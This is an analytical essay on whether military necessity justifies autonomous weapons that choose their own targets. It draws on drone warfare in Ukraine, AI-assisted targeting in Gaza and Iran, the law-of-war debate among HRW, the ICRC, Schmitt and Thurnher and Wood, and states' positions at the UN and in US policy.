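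Militaries can also defeat jamming while leaving the pilot in control to the end. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect. But Jajcay notes that the cable snags, the drone cannot easily circle, and with 10 kilometres of cable it costs about twice as much as a radio model. Even so, CEPA found fibre-optic drones dominating the battlefield while units waited for the AI to improve. According to The Strategist, Russia has also made its drones relay signals to one another so that jamming one path does not break the connection.

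### Locking on and choosing

These hit rates do not show that a drone needs to choose its own target. Ordinarily, a person chooses the target and the guidance module's software only follows it, which does not make the drone an autonomous weapon.

The distinction between improving a pilot's aim and choosing a target is less clear in practice than on paper. The pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that the guidance software can recognise cars and motorcycles, and that it will correct towards a car if the pilot sets an aim point two or three kilometres away from it. This only improves the aim when there is one car on an empty road, but if there are two, the software may be selecting which one to hit.

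Some long-range drones may also choose their own targets. Ukraine launches the Hornet, an American design, towards an area that may be more than 100 miles away. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, who says that AI then directs the drones on to Russian military targets "as they find them". By that description, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says only that such drones home in "semi-autonomously", which could mean that a person picks the target. It counts 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. The evidence of autonomy is clearer for Russia's V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian examinations of captured V2Us, which lacked the parts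 an operator would need to control them.

Whether jamming forces a drone to choose its own target depends on when the link fails and whether the target moves. If the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, the drone only has to lock on to it. If the target is a bridge or a fuel depot, planners can mark it on a satellite image before launch, and the drone can navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The argument for letting the drone choose is strong only for moving targets beyond the reach of any working link, such as supply trucks far behind the front, but nobody can correct a mistake on those flights. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could go wrong and endanger civilians or its own side.

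### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in the best-documented case of a machine apparently picking its own aim point. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting had killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

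Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found cameras in the wreckage of this drone and others like it, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six of the drones flew together in the attack, and none transmitted radio signals. The wreckage also contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images stored on it, which would help the drone stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

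The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. The code is weaker evidence of what happened that day, because it shows what the software could recognise, not which target it selected. Investigators believe the drone was heading for propane tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Meduza adds that *The New York Times*, which broke the story, showed the wreckage of two other drones but not of the one that killed the three civilians.

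If this account is right, the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure. People had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software flew the drone into a building on the way. A pilot with a working link might have steered round the building or called off the attack. Jamming does not explain why the software had to choose what to hit at the station, because the tanks there do not move and the operators could have marked them on a picture before launch.

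A pilot might not have spared the civilians. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, notes that Russian pilots watching live video hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry found that these attacks amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Ukraine is now trying to defeat the recognition software as well as the radio link. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disguise them from drones' cameras. Russia has continued its experiments. On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. "Autonomous guidance" may mean only that a drone navigates without satellites, though some Russian designs can also find and select targets.

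### Keeping soldiers out of danger

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that Ukraine cannot match Russia's manpower. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed shared the central aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with machines. CSIS calls this an existential necessity for Ukraine's armed forces.

Ukraine already uses machines for much of its fighting. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones made over 95% of strikes, and called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In April President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*). Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year.

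A robot protects soldiers by keeping them away from the fighting, whether or not it chooses its own targets. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people steered all of the robots by remote control.

Remote control does not remove all the danger, because drone crews still have to get within range. One pilot told CEPA of walking five to seven kilometres to a position while enemy drones searched overhead. Drones that fly most of the way themselves, or better communications, would let crews stay further back. Aloian expects the people who approve interceptions to work from Kyiv, Lviv or even other countries.

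Autonomy could also save labour. An FPV drone normally needs a pilot, and often a navigator, for the whole flight. Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from receiving a request to hitting the target, so one pilot could complete about four attacks an hour. If software prepared the route and flew the drone, including the final approach, a person who spent one minute examining each target and approving the attack could handle 60 attacks an hour. That automation would save 14 of the 15 minutes, and removing human approval as well would save only one more.

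Autonomy also shortens training. The basic course for Ukrainian pilots takes about five weeks, according to Jajcay, while CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. This lets an army use people who would never have become skilled pilots but can still decide what to attack.

One person could not spend a full minute on each of 100 drones that reached 100 targets in the same minute, but the attacker could stagger the launches or share the approvals among several people. Mass attacks of this kind are also some way off. When CSIS wrote its report, Ukraine was only experimenting with small swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. Automatic driving for ground robots is newer still. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported on 2 December that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation for a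 ground robot on a combat mission. The article called this a world first.

### More targets than people can check

The argument from volume mostly concerns decision-support systems, which propose targets but do not fire. Two well-known examples, both used by Israel in Gaza, are Lavender, which listed people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which proposed buildings and other structures as targets. Critics and the Israeli military describe the human role in this process very differently.

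*AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) overstates its source when it says the Israeli military told journalists that it had not thoroughly vetted the lists Lavender produced. The source, a report in the magazine *+972*, relied on intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, not on an official statement. The military maintains that people identify and approve every target.

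Both accounts could be true, because an officer can formally approve a target after hardly looking at it. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) says operators in Gaza spent only seconds on each approval. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on such systems. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each target, what other intelligence they consulted, how many proposals they rejected and how often the list was wrong.

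Time pressure makes careless approval more likely. Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the ICRC, told Gault that people tend to trust automated systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or pressed for time, which is "exactly the situation" of soldiers in war.

The pace was faster still in the war against Iran. According to Hehir, the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than were hit in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State group. American officials have confirmed that AI assisted the air strikes, and they say it makes the strikes more precise.

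A rate of 1,000 targets a day need not overwhelm human review. If one analyst spent half an hour on each target, the work would take 500 hours, which about 63 analysts could complete in an eight-hour shift. Unlike the crew of a ship under missile attack, they could divide the work and do much of it before the war began, because targets such as airfields and bunkers don't move. Hehir also writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour. At that pace, 500 analysts would have to work at once, unless they had prepared the targets beforehand.

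In missile defence the enemy decides how many missiles arrive and when, but in an air campaign the attacker largely sets the pace. Software that proposes more targets helps to create the shortage of reviewers that commanders then cite as a reason to automate. An army that cannot check 1,000 targets in a day can attack fewer. This puts it at a much greater military disadvantage if the targets it skips include missile launchers about to fire than if they are warehouses.

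The number of errors also grows with the number of strikes. If 3% of strikes hit the wrong target, 100 strikes a day produce three errors and 1,000 produce 30. Software that raised the pace from 100 to 1,000 would have to cut the error rate to 0.3% to keep the daily number of errors at three.

The worst known disaster of the campaign was the bombing of a school in Minab, which killed nearly 200 children and teachers. Hehir presents it as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence, and acknowledges that most accounts blame human error. It is not publicly known whether software proposed the school as a target or passed on outdated information that a person failed to check. AI's use elsewhere in the campaign does not show that it caused this strike, but it could still have contributed, since the human error may have been to trust its recommendation.

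Better records would help test officials' claim that AI makes strikes more precise and critics' claim that it kills more civilians. Hehir reports that when journalists asked about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the US Department of War replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. If armed forces do not record which strikes relied on AI, nobody can compare error rates with and without it, so neither side can prove its claim.

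### From missiles to people

The argument from speed supports automatic fire at missiles and rockets, and perhaps at the fastest drones, none of which carry people. It does not support automatic fire at infantry, who move much more slowly. A crewed jet can fly nearly as fast as a missile, so even a defensive system needs a target profile and operators that can tell the two apart.

Jamming partly supports the case for autonomous attacks on people. RBC-Ukraine reports that the TFL-1 module lets drones strike soldiers as well as equipment after the pilot has lost control. At 80 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about 22 seconds to cover the last 500 metres and 45 seconds to cover a kilometre. This delay matters more for soldiers than for equipment, because a soldier may drop a rifle and raise both hands before the drone arrives. Artillery has a similar problem, since nobody can call back a shell.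 The danger is greater when a drone searches for people by itself, because it may find someone whom no commander has seen.

A shortage of soldiers has no such limit, because much of what infantry do is fight other infantry. Ukraine may already have tried replacing them with weapons that choose human targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June 2026 report that drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, with no human oversight. The report is unconfirmed and seems to conflict with the CSIS study of March 2025, which found no full autonomy on the battlefield and people making every decision to attack. However, the study's interviews about normal practice could easily have missed a small, secret test.

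The argument from volume also applies to human targets, and Lavender's lists contained only people. But it supports using software to sort intelligence, not using weapons that attack without approval. When an analyst has hours to investigate a person, neither the speed of a missile nor a broken radio link justifies limiting the analyst to seconds.

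## Whether a need to attack justifies leaving the choice of target to a machine

Jamming and the speed of combat can leave an army unable to attack except with a weapon that picks its own target. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that even then the army must not use one, because only a person may decide whom or what to attack. Their opponents reply that the law of war regulates attacks, not weapons, and that a commander may even be obliged to use such a machine if it is accurate enough.

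### Whether necessity needs a human judge

Much of the legal debate goes back to *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. The report objected that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm the weapons did.

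The report also argued that a machine cannot tell a necessary attack from a needless one, because military necessity depends on the situation at that moment, and assessing the situation takes human judgement, which a machine lacks. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a weapon that keeps attacking a person who is no longer fighting. Suppose a robot sentry has shot an intruder, who now lies on the ground. A second shot is pointless if the intruder is badly wounded, but not if the intruder is reaching for a grenade, and a sensor may not detect the difference.

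In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) replied that necessity is a principle underlying the whole law of war, not a separate test that a weapon can fail. They argued that particular rules already impose the limits Human Rights Watch wanted necessity to impose. An object is a lawful target only if attacking it brings a military advantage. A strike that harms civilians and brings no advantage is disproportionate. Another rule protects people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Schmitt and Thurnher added that even if necessity were a separate test, autonomous weapons would not all fail it, because it is useful for an army to be able to attack without endangering an operator.

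They are right about how the law is built, but their reply doesn't solve the problem. The sentry still has to recognise a wounded person, only now under the rule on people who are out of action. The requirement of military advantage applies to objects, and an enemy soldier is a lawful target without it. No rule therefore forbids the needless killing of a soldier who is unhurt and has not surrendered, unless one accepts the ICRC's disputed Interpretive Guidance. And if necessity is not a test of whether a weapon is lawful, a government cannot prove a weapon lawful by showing how badly it needs it.

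The two sides also disagree about when humans must make the judgement. Human Rights Watch thought that programmers could never reproduce the mental processes needed to judge proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher agreed that machines would not soon be good at this, but argued that people could do it for them in advance. A commander or programmer could set a limit on civilian harm for each type of target, such as one civilian for an enemy tank in intense fighting, and the weapon would not fire if it calculated that the attack would exceed the limit. A commander who thought that destroying a tank that week was not worth any civilian's life would lower the limit or not use the weapon.

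Schmitt and Thurnher themselves point out that this method has a weakness, because a judgement made at launch goes out of date. Planners may have watched an area for weeks to learn when people come and go, but habits change, and the longer a weapon operates after its last human instruction, the less reasonable the decision to launch it becomes. Commanders who expect jamming should assume that launch is probably their last chance to exercise judgement. Jamming therefore strengthens the military case for autonomy while making the commander's advance judgement less reliable.

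### Judging every strike before launch

The ICRC also expects the user to judge in advance. Its case for tight limits on autonomous weapons runs roughly as follows.

1. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind people. A machine can measure and compare, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful.
2. Nobody intervenes between activation and strike, so the user must make that determination before switching the weapon on. The attack therefore begins at activation, much as several rules on landmines apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.
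3. Since the user does not yet know what will trigger a strike, every strike the weapon could make must be lawful, allowing for any change in circumstances that is reasonably foreseeable.
4. Nobody can ensure this unless the possible outcomes are few. That requires targets that are military by nature, a small area, a short time, a limited number of strikes and no civilians nearby.

An army that ignores these limits risks what the ICRC calls "blind firing". Attackers have to take only feasible precautions, and military need enters this reasoning only because feasibility depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations.

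Schmitt and Thurnher would say that the third step is too strict, since the law requires commanders to be reasonable, not perfect. But the ICRC counts only changes that the user could reasonably foresee, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as one attack. For the ICRC, each time the weapon selects and engages something, that is an attack, which must be lawful by itself. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood (2026), who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, agrees that only people attack and that they have finished deciding when they launch the weapon. But he infers that the user attacks the military objective they sent the weapon against, and that whatever the weapon does next is an effect of that attack, as a shell's path is an effect of firing the gun. On his view, if the weapon selects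 a civilian by mistake, the death is incidental harm. The law tolerates such harm if it is not excessive and the attacker could not feasibly have reduced it.

Suppose a weapon sent against ten armoured vehicles will probably hit a tractor too. On Wood's view, the user weighs the harm to the tractor and its driver against the military value of the ten vehicles. On the ICRC's view, hitting the tractor is a separate attack on a civilian object, and a user who could foresee it must not launch the weapon, however many armoured vehicles it would destroy. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as an attack, so existing law does not clearly settle the matter. Wood's reading suits a weapon confined to one building or one column of vehicles. It is much less convincing for a weapon that roams a district, because the "objective" is then only a category of target, and the user could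 describe almost any mistake as a side effect of pursuing it.

Wood also thinks critics misread the duty of distinction. The duty falls on the people who attack, and nobody expects a bomb or a rifle to tell soldiers from civilians. If a machine is bad at telling them apart, that limits where an army may use it but does not make it illegal everywhere. Wood also complains that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly, although Wood's article adopts the same definition. The complaint is still useful as a warning against generalising, because a machine's inability to recognise a civilian is irrelevant if it shoots only at missiles. But the ICRC accepts such weapons, and according to Schmitt and Thurnher, even Human Rights Watch did not propose in 2012 to ban defensive systems that people supervise.

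### Why people are the hardest targets

A tank remains a military object, but a person's legal status can change within seconds and may depend on intention. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who means to profit from the weapons remains protected from attack, but one who makes the same movements to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts.

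Surrender is hard to recognise too, because armies have no agreed sign for it. France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, but Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy lines to get help. The ICRC adds that a swarm of weapons unable to recognise such people could strike the same group repeatedly, hitting soldiers whom the first strike had disabled. That might violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

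Wood replies that the law is less demanding than this suggests. It protects soldiers who *clearly express* an intention to surrender, so their enemies do not have to guess what they intend, and software can recognise someone who puts down a rifle and raises both hands. It protects the wounded if an attacker *should recognise* that they are out of action, which depends on what that attacker can see or hear. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at each person before firing. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench can do neither, and does not break the law by making a second pass. Wood concludes that the standard for an autonomous weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. The weapon needs at least some means of recognising the wounded, unless its users deploy it so that it cannot hit them again, for example by limiting it to one strike.

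The comparison with a pilot is fair for a weapon that attacks from far away, but misleading for a small drone hovering a few metres above the trench, whose camera may record raised hands in detail. Schmitt and Thurnher offer a better test for cases of doubt, which is whether a reasonable person would attack given all the information available to the weapon. They also think an attacker must, where feasible, make full use of any sensor that would make identification more reliable. Under these rules, an army could not excuse a mistake on the grounds that its software did not use what the camera recorded.

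Wood's reply is also strongest for wars between uniformed armies. In many civil wars, fighters dress like everyone else, and civilians may carry rifles for protection. Wood accepts that a machine in such a war should usually treat people as civilians until they use their weapons in an attack, as a soldier should. A machine that follows this rule will treat a lookout with a mobile phone or a porter carrying ammunition as a civilian. It would be safer for civilians, but an army that says it needs the weapon to find hidden fighters would gain little from it.

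### When the machine is the more careful weapon

Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer critics by citing the duty to take precautions in attack. An attacker must choose, among the feasible weapons that would achieve the same military result, the one likely to do civilians the least harm. If that is an autonomous weapon, the commander has to use it. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, since an army without the more accurate machine could lawfully use a less accurate weapon as long as the harm was not excessive. They accept that, under the same rule, using an autonomous weapon is illegal if a weapon under human control would do less harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator.

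Wood illustrates the argument with an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work there alongside the soldiers, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. Wood assumes that the target is valuable enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everybody in the command centre and might damage the offices. The alternative is a small drone with a gun, which recognises uniforms with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. It would kill all the soldiers. It would also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Since the bomb would be lawful and the drone would kill fewer civilians, Wood argues that the attacker must use the drone, unless the army needs it intact for another mission.

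On the ICRC's understanding of an attack, the drone's user would be launching several attacks on civilians, knowing that such attacks were likely. Wood answers that the bomb cannot distinguish a cleaner from a colonel, so this objection would rule out the bomb too. That does not quite meet the objection, because the bomb kills the cleaner for being inside a lawful target, whereas the drone shoots the cleaner after misclassifying them as a lawful target. Still, it would be strange to prefer a rule under which all ten civilians die to one under which four die.

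The example also omits the option of using the same drone with a person approving each shot. If a video link works inside the building, an operator could see that the supposed rifle is a mop, so the duty to take precautions would favour keeping the operator. The ICRC argues more generally that if a weapon that lets a person intervene is feasible and would reduce the harm, the rules may require it, and that an attacker cannot use as an excuse that the autonomous weapon was too fast for anyone to stop. Wood's conclusion is sound only if no working video link is available.

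Wood's figures are invented, as the article says, and a real army would need evidence that its weapon performs as well, not just proof that soldiers behave badly. Wood's earlier paper, *The Problem with Killer Robots*, cites a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Surgeon General published in 2006. 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily, and troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. A machine does not get angry, but the survey did not measure how often a machine would shoot a cleaner. An operator watching a screen in safety may also behave differently from a frightened marine.

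A convincing trial of an autonomous weapon would compare it with the best feasible alternative, including the same weapon with a person approving its targets. It would count civilians harmed for each military target destroyed, because a simple count of civilians harmed would favor a weapon that rarely fires. The test area would need a realistic mix of soldiers and civilians. The ICRC notes that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime, so the trial would also need an opponent trying to deceive the sensors. Someone other than the manufacturer should keep the records. Even with these safeguards, a good result in open country would be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city.

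### Killing when no soldier is at risk

In the same early paper, Wood uses the claims made for robots' precision to argue against letting them kill.

1. Suppose that robots aim better than soldiers, assess situations faster and can move closer to a target, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys them.
2. Such a robot could usually put an enemy soldier out of action without aiming to kill, for instance by shooting at the legs.
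3. The law forbids weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, and the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration treats disabling the enemy's soldiers as sufficient for victory.
4. A robot designed to kill would therefore inflict deaths that its users did not need, and would be unlawful.

A simpler moral argument is that soldiers may kill in self-defence, because the enemy threatens their lives. A robot's operator is in no danger, so on this view the operator lacks that justification and should try to capture or disable the enemy instead. Wood cites the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argued in 2002 that when one side fights without risk, its use of force should count morally as policing, not war.

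The argument from self-defence is wrong about the law, which allows an army to attack enemy combatants even when they pose no immediate threat, such as when they are asleep in a barracks. Morality may demand more than the law does, but the argument would then apply equally to long-range artillery and remotely piloted drones, so it is not a reason to object to autonomy in particular.

Wood's argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns how an army designs a weapon and does not require human soldiers to aim for the legs. However, it depends on disabling being as effective as killing, and Wood concedes that the objection from necessity fails if lethal robots fight better, which they may well do. A soldier with a shattered knee can sometimes still fire a rifle or call in artillery, and may bleed to death anyway if help does not come. The explosive drones that do so much of the killing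 in Ukraine cannot be aimed to wound rather than kill. Somebody also has to collect and guard the prisoners. Even if the robot's operator is safe, a machine gunner whom the robot spares may kill infantry in the next field.

The absence of risk matters more for precautions, because how much an attacker must do to verify a target depends partly on the danger of waiting. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure has a rifle or a spade may have only seconds to decide, but a robot can go closer or wait until someone shoots at it. Schmitt and Thurnher count this among the advantages of autonomous weapons. An army that claims this advantage can hardly cite the danger of waiting as an excuse when its machine shoots too soon. The operator's safety therefore increases the protection owed to anyone who might be a civilian, but not to someone the attacker has reliably identified as an enemy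 soldier.

Wood also argues that even where killing is necessary, a robot could carry out the rest of its mission alone and leave the decision to use lethal force to a person. To justify a fully autonomous lethal weapon, its supporters therefore have to show both that some situations require killing and that the machine cannot, or should not, leave that decision to a person.

### The choice not to shoot

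*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) assumes for the sake of argument that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, but still objects to them. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires it. The paper cites George Orwell, who once held fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he also did not feel like shooting a man who looked so much like a fellow creature.

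A weapon programmed to attack everything that matches its profile leaves no room for such a change of heart. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies that now use only part of the force the law allows would come to use all of it, all the time, against every lawful target. They also think human dignity requires the outcome to stay open until the last moment, for both the attacker and the person under attack.

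Soldiers' feelings lead to massacres as well as to mercy, so the objection to letting a machine choose targets rests on a person's ability to decide, whatever the motive. But much ordinary warfare already lacks a last-minute choice. A howitzer crew, for example, never sees the people it fires at. The objection is strongest where autonomous weapons would replace people who do see their targets, such as infantry and the pilots of small drones. Nobody knows how often such people decline to shoot, so it is hard to weigh the lives they spare against those that a more accurate machine might save. A commander can also preserve some restraint by launching fewer autonomous weapons or limiting their targets to vehicles.

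Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. They also concede that it would be weaker against machines designed to hold back as people sometimes do, although they see few signs that states plan to build them. They find no explicit rule in the law of war that requires human control over each attack, and they look for support in the Martens Clause and, with more optimism, in human rights law. Their argument is more a moral case for developing the law than a description of what it now forbids.

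### A jammed drone over a shared road

Suppose an army is defending a town against an assault it expects within two days. The enemy brings up ammunition along a road through farmland and jams radio links over a 10-kilometre stretch of it. Farmers and fleeing families use the same road. The defenders have explosive drones with software that can recognise army trucks. There are three separate questions about necessity: whether the army needs to attack the trucks, whether it needs to use this weapon, and whether it needs to remove the human decision.

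Stopping the ammunition trucks would weaken the assault, which is a real military advantage. But the army might achieve the same by hitting the depot where the trucks load or a bridge on their route, and planners could mark either on a map beforehand. Attacking the trucks on the road is necessary only if there are no such targets or the army can't reach them.

The drone is the right weapon. The road is beyond the range of the defenders' artillery, and strong air defences would probably shoot down an aircraft. A drone's small warhead also endangers fewer passers-by than a bomb.

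If a pilot can mark a truck before the link fails, the drone only has to follow it. A second drone might relay the signal, or a reconnaissance aircraft outside the jammed area might photograph a truck and send the picture to the drone before the drone flies in. At 40 kilometres an hour a truck takes 15 minutes to cross the stretch, so a person would have time to approve the target. American policy in 2012, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

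Even if none of these methods works, so that the army needs the attack, the drone and the drone's own choice of target, the strike may still be illegal. Suppose the software recognises 95% of army trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. During the day, 20 army trucks and 400 civilian vehicles use the road, which produces 19 correct matches and 8 false ones. If the vehicles arrive in random order and the drone attacks the first match, the chance that it hits civilians is 8 in 27, or about 30%. After a night-time curfew, the road carries 20 army trucks but only 10 civilian vehicles. With the same software, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.2 and the chance of hitting civilians to about 1%.

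The ICRC would call the daytime flight an indiscriminate attack, because the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike. Wood would weigh the risk against the advantage, but destroying one truckload of ammunition is a small advantage to set against a 30% chance of killing a family, and the army could wait until dark. The two positions are closer on a night flight, though the ICRC would still want the army to make sure the road was empty of civilians.

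Now suppose the enemy also moves ammunition in 20 requisitioned civilian trucks, and the defenders widen the target profile to include them. The profile now describes an ordinary truck, so it might match 30% of civilian vehicles. By day there would be about 38 correct matches and 120 false ones, so about three strikes in four would hit civilians. Even at night, about 7% would. Some of the correct matches would be doubtful targets too. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles to evacuate casualties and to carry supplies, and a truck that took ammunition to the front in the evening may be bringing wounded soldiers back by midnight.

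## How governments and armed forces invoke necessity

Governments that defend autonomous weapons seldom invoke military necessity in its legal sense. They more often cite military benefits, lawful use or national security, which are different arguments.

- *Military necessity* is a claim of need within the law of war, so a government relying on it has to show the need and obey the rules as well.
- *Military benefit* means that a weapon helps, for example by hitting more accurately or saving labour. An army can benefit from a weapon that it could manage without.
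- *Lawful use* means that no law forbids what the army is doing. It involves no claim of need at all.
- *National security* is the safety of the state as a whole. Domestic laws give governments special powers to protect it, such as the power to exclude a supplier, but the law of war does not accept it as a ground for an attack.

### What states told the United Nations in 2024

In February 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked states for their views on lethal autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024, A/79/88) contains their answers.

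Paragraph 22 lists military necessity, distinction, proportionality and precautions among the principles that states must respect when they choose their weapons. Egypt likewise wants autonomous weapons to conform to "humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction". Used this way, necessity limits the weapons and does not justify having them.

Paragraph 50 lists the reasons for having autonomous weapons as "legitimate military benefits". Supporters expect these weapons to keep soldiers safer, make better use of labour, spare civilians through greater precision and avoid mistakes caused by operators' mental or physical state.

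Russia says that any military use of autonomous weapons should respect "proportionality between military necessity and the damage inflicted". The ordinary proportionality rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Replacing advantage with necessity could make the test stricter, because an army does not need every attack that would be useful. But it could also make the test looser, if an army in trouble argues that its great need justifies great damage. The Russian text does not rule out this argument, which was Bordwell's worry about Kriegsraison.

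When Russia argues against new restrictions, however, it cites the benefits of autonomous weapons. It describes them as potentially more effective than a human operator and less prone to errors caused by the operator's state of mind or "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Russia accepts that people should have control over the weapons but would let each state decide how. Its wording also allows an "upper-level control system" to intervene instead of a human operator, and that system could be another machine. Russia's delegate was still opposing new restrictions in September 2026.

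Israel claims necessity most directly, telling the Secretary-General that autonomous weapons "may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations". It considers existing law sufficient and denies that international law requires human control. Israel and India both praise the CCW as a forum that can balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. India adds that states "inhabit differing security realities", implying that some need weapons more than others.

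If Hayashi is right that states account for military necessity when they write the rules, treaty negotiations are the proper place to raise it. But neither Israel nor India named a mission that only an autonomous weapon could carry out, so other negotiators have little to consider.

China avoids the phrase "military necessity". It argues that blanket bans would undermine states' "legitimate defence capabilities", which is closer to the language of self-defence than to the law on how armies fight. China is also less satisfied with existing law than Russia or Israel, and sees considerable uncertainty about whether that law is adequate for these weapons. It would consider a treaty banning weapons it considers "unacceptable", modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. It would permit "acceptable" ones with measures to reduce the risks, so how much China would give up depends on where it draws the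 line between the two classes.

The United States and Britain do not use the phrase either. In its submission, the United States defends autonomous weapons as both lawful and beneficial. It notes that states have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets, including the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defence system, and argues that such weapons can hit military targets with less risk to civilians. As the technology improves, it expects autonomous functions to be "more appropriate than manual control" in more situations. Britain similarly argues that autonomy can lead to better decisions, and insists that the law of war has "no waivers or exemptions".

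Claims that a weapon is lawful and useful are easier to defend than claims that it is necessary, because a government does not have to show that there is no alternative. But they do not explain why a person could not approve the target when there is time to do so.

### The American standard of human judgment

Since 2024, the United States has moved closer to claiming that it needs autonomous weapons, although its main written policy has not visibly changed. That policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

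The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its submission to the United Nations, the United States explains that no single level is appropriate for every situation, and that the aim is for machines to carry out what commanders and operators intend. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other governments prefer, because it thinks a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties.

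A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves each interception. For a drone searching a road that farmers also use, the appropriate level of judgment might require a person to approve every strike. The standard leaves that decision to the department and, contrary to a common assumption, does not require a person in the loop.

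Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and instead sets requirements for such systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revision showed the department was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

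The directive requires senior officials to review many kinds of autonomous weapon before the department develops them and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary of defense may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the legal review, which checks whether a weapon is lawful.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the update to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published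 an update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the public standard.

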